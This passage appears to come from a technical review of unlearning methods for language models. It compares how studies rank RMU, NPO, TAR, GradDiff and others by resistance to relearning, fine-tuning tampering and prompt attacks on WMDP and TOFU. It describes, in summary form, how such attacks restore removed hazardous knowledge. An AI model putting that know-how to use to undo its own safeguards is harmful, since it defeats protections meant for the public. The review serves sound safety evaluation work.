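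The particular RMU model used is a stronger candidate explanation. The student project took its RMU model from the company Scale AI and its NPO model from Fan and Wang's laboratory at Michigan State. Before the attack, that NPO model scored about the same as the one Wang and colleagues had made from Llama (27% on WMDP-Bio and 57% on MMLU), and it may be the same one. That leaves the RMU model as the obvious difference between the two experiments on Llama. RMU models can differ a great deal, because the method's behaviour depends on which layers it trains, how large the noise is and how heavily the retain term counts. Ataee and Triantafillou list a single set of RMU settings for all their models. Those settings left Llama-3.1-8B at 33% on WMDP-Bio but had no effect on Qwen3-32B, which scored 83%.

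The length of the attack might matter too, since RMU's noise might survive one pass through the training data and fail later. Fan and colleagues' 250 steps amount to about one pass through GSM8K. Wang and colleagues kept training until the unlearned models had caught up on the new task, and RMU lost its unlearning faster than NPO over repeated passes. This happened on both GSM8K and AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic.

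The attack on Qwen may also have been much weaker against RMU than against NPO. The RMU model already solved 90% of the maths problems, so training had few mistakes to correct and may hardly have changed the weights. The NPO model solved none, so training had to change it a lot. Measuring how far the weights moved in each model would test this.

None of these explanations has been tested. Fan and colleagues have released their models, so someone could run the same GSM8K attack, with the same settings, on those models and the student project's six, and record accuracy throughout. If the two RMU models still behaved differently, the difference would come from how they were trained.

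### The six methods that two large comparisons share

Che et al. and Fan et al. both attacked GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RR, TAR and ELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both used Wikipedia text as the retain set, and many of the later study's settings came from the earlier one. With such similar setups, these two studies should be the most likely to rank the methods in the same order.

| Method | Che and colleagues: accuracy after best tampering attack | Fan and colleagues: result in words |
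|---|---|---|
| TAR | 36% | Resists both kinds of fine-tuning |
| RMU | 57% | Weaker against in-domain relearning, stronger against unrelated training |
| RMU+LAT | 64% | No consistent gain over RMU |
| RR | 66% | Weaker against in-domain relearning |
| GradDiff | 67% | Generally among the stronger methods against in-domain relearning |
| ELM | 71% | Weaker against in-domain relearning, almost defenceless against prompts |

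The two studies rank the methods in mostly the same order. The exception is GradDiff, which came second to last in Che and colleagues' study but did well in Fan and colleagues' study, possibly because it faced a weaker attack there. Fan and colleagues ran a single relearning attack of 100 steps, whereas Che and colleagues ran several tampering attacks and reported the most successful one. Both studies found that TAR badly damaged the model's written answers.

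Another possible cause is the use of LoRA. According to the appendix to their paper, Che and colleagues used LoRA for GradDiff, RR and ELM, and full fine-tuning for the other five methods. Tampering recovered the most unlearned knowledge from the three LoRA methods. If LoRA had no effect, those three would rank lowest by chance one time in 56. But only one point separates RR from RepNoise, the next method up, so the result could still be chance. Training each method both ways would settle whether the ranking reflects the unlearning method or the use of LoRA.

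A rank correlation puts a number on how well two orders agree. The usual one, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's ranks in the two lists. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give about 0 on average. Short lists can agree by chance, so chance is an unlikely explanation only when the value is at least about 0.89 for six methods, or about 0.74 for eight.

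Fan and colleagues show their attack results as heat maps, and their text gives only part of the order. If TAR came first and GradDiff second under in-domain relearning, which fits their description, the correlation with Che and colleagues' order would be between −0.09 and 0.66, depending on how the other four methods ranked. The difference in GradDiff's rank would be enough on its own to prevent close agreement between the two studies.

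The rankings can be compared for prompt attacks, because Jang and colleagues tested the same eight methods as Che and colleagues, also on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two studies' rankings have a correlation of 0.41 when methods are ranked by accuracy after the best prompt, and 0.16 when they are ranked by the increase in accuracy. ELM had the largest increase in both studies. Most of the other methods were within a few points of one another, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from near-ties that fell in a different order.

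### What happens when broken models are left out?

A ranking by resistance alone rewards methods that ruin the model, so a sensible reader would first exclude those. But the winner then depends on where the cut-off is. Applying different rules to Che and colleagues' results gives the following:

| Minimum utility, as a share of the original model's score | Methods excluded | Most resistant of the rest (accuracy after tampering) |
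|---|---|---|
| None | None | TAR (36%) |
| 80% on MMLU | None | TAR (36%) |
| 90% on MMLU | TAR, GradDiff | RMU (57%) |
| 80% on MT-Bench | TAR, GradDiff | RMU (57%) |
| 90% on MT-Bench | TAR, GradDiff, RMU | RMU+LAT and PB&J (64%) |

An 80% limit on MMLU admits two models that could barely write. The strictest limit on MT-Bench excludes RMU, the most resistant of the methods that left a usable model. The remaining methods stay in the same order, but any of three methods can rank first depending on the limit.

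Excluding TAR and GradDiff also lowers the correlation between Che and colleagues' prompt results and those of Jang and colleagues from 0.41 to 0.20. Some of the agreement between the two studies came from models too damaged to answer well under any prompt.

The same choice affects how NPO compares with RMU. In Fan and colleagues' main experiment, NPO kept only about 72% of the original model's MMLU score, so an 80% limit would exclude it. On Qwen, NPO scored 72% on MMLU and RMU scored 76%, so an MMLU limit would do little to separate them. A limit based on GSM8K would exclude NPO immediately. Similarly, IDK+AP ranks above DPO for overall robustness, but Fan and colleagues ranked it last of twelve methods when they combined forgetting with utility.

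### Newer rankings on TOFU

Rankings on TOFU are even less consistent. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, compared eight methods on a three-billion-parameter model that had to forget 1% of the benchmark's authors. A language model graded how much each answer leaked, on a scale from 0 to 2. Before any attack, SimNPO scored 1.83, RMU 1.59, GradDiff 1.50 and NPO 1.23. PDU, another recent method, scored 0.62, and BLADE scored 0.01.

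Four studies now allow a comparison of NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU:

| Study | Basis of the ranking | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenUnlearning* | Forgetting, privacy and utility, no attack | SimNPO, RMU, NPO |
| *BLADE* | Leakage and answer quality, no attack | NPO, RMU, SimNPO |
| Gupta and colleagues | Leakage under eight prompt styles | NPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Rybak and colleagues | Leakage under a long prompt search | RMU, NPO, SimNPO |

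The four studies ranked the three methods in four different orders, out of six possible. *OpenUnlearning* and *BLADE* ranked them in exactly opposite orders, but they measured different things. NPO dropped in *OpenUnlearning*'s ranking because of a poor privacy score, and *BLADE* doesn't include one. Gupta and colleagues' scores for NPO and SimNPO were also too close to tell apart. Even so, a developer who looked up "the best method on TOFU" would get an answer that depended mostly on which paper they found first.

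A high rank before an attack was also a poor guide to how well a method did afterwards. In *BLADE*, fine-tuning the unlearned models for one pass through the forget set worsened the results of both BLADE and PDU, the top two methods in the table.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) has one of the broadest designs so far. It tests fourteen methods on Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights, repeats runs with three random seeds, and trains or prompts the model on some forgotten facts before testing it on others. Its methods change the training loss or imitate another model's outputs, so the comparison doesn't show where representation-based methods such as RMU rank.

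### When can an ordering be trusted?

Ataee and Triantafillou gave every unlearned model the same relearning attack with a fixed budget, and wrote that only the methods' ranking at that budget was meaningful. They didn't claim to measure how robust any method was in absolute terms.

Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, also looks at what unlearning did inside the model. For each weight, it measures how strongly a small change would affect the model's loss on a given set of texts $C$. It then compares these sensitivities, $\hat F$, in the original model $\theta$ and the unlearned model $\theta'$:

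$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed them by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on harmless text from the same field and 0.2% on Wikipedia, so its effect was mostly limited to the targeted field. GradDiff changed them by 2.8%, 4.7% and 11.4%, so it did the most damage to ordinary text. TRIAGE labels a method "no-op" if every change is below 1.5%, and "globally destructive" if Wikipedia changed about as much as the targeted field.

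The next table sorts the methods on Llama-3.1-8B by how much accuracy the attack added, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Effect of unlearning | WMDP-Bio, before → after attack | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | Almost none | 70.5 → 70.5 | −0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Destroyed the model | 24.7 → 24.7 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | Destroyed the model | 24.7 → 27.2 | 0.2 |
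| ATU | Almost none | 69.8 → 70.5 | 0.3 |
| Obliviate | Almost none | 70.0 → 70.7 | 0.6 |
| LoKU+FILA | Destroyed the model | 23.4 → 24.8 | 1.2 |
| DPO | Slight forgetting | 64.1 → 69.8 | 5.9 |
| NPO | Partial forgetting | 52.9 → 69.4 | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | Partial forgetting | 50.2 → 69.7 | 17.3 |
| RMU | Strong forgetting | 32.9 → 69.4 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | Strong forgetting | 26.9 → 68.7 | 30.2 |

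This ranking is useless as a measure of resistance. The top six methods either did nothing or badly damaged the model. The other five all returned to within about a point of the original model's biology accuracy, so none of them resisted the attack. Their order reflects only how much each had removed, with the method that removed least ranked highest.

A fixed budget makes the attack fair, but this budget was too large to tell the working methods apart. A shorter attack, stopped while scores were still climbing, might have separated them. The models should also have forgotten equally much before the attack, as they had in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Łucki and colleagues' test with five examples comes close to meeting both conditions, since NPO and RMU started within half a point of each other and NPO was still well short of full recovery. NPO's lead over RMU in that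 test is believable for those two models at that budget.

The same confusion between resistance and the amount removed may affect TRIAGE's main predictive result. Across the eleven attacked models, those that changed more internally on the forget set tended to gain more under attack (rank correlation 0.65). But a method that unlearns more usually changes the model more and also gives the attacker more to recover.

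Changing the base model can produce an unrelated ranking. The gains of the eleven methods have a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.03 between Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. The main reason is that the same settings caused very different amounts of unlearning on the two models. RSV, a representation-based method, had no effect on Llama but lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 28%, and its gain went from the smallest on Llama to the second largest on Zephyr. Adaptive RMU showed the opposite pattern.

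The attack results on Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, are even less informative, because only one of the eleven methods, Adaptive RMU, had lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy before the attack, and only by seven points. The attack barely raised accuracy for the other ten because they had not removed any knowledge to recover, so their results are not evidence that unlearning lasts longer in larger models.
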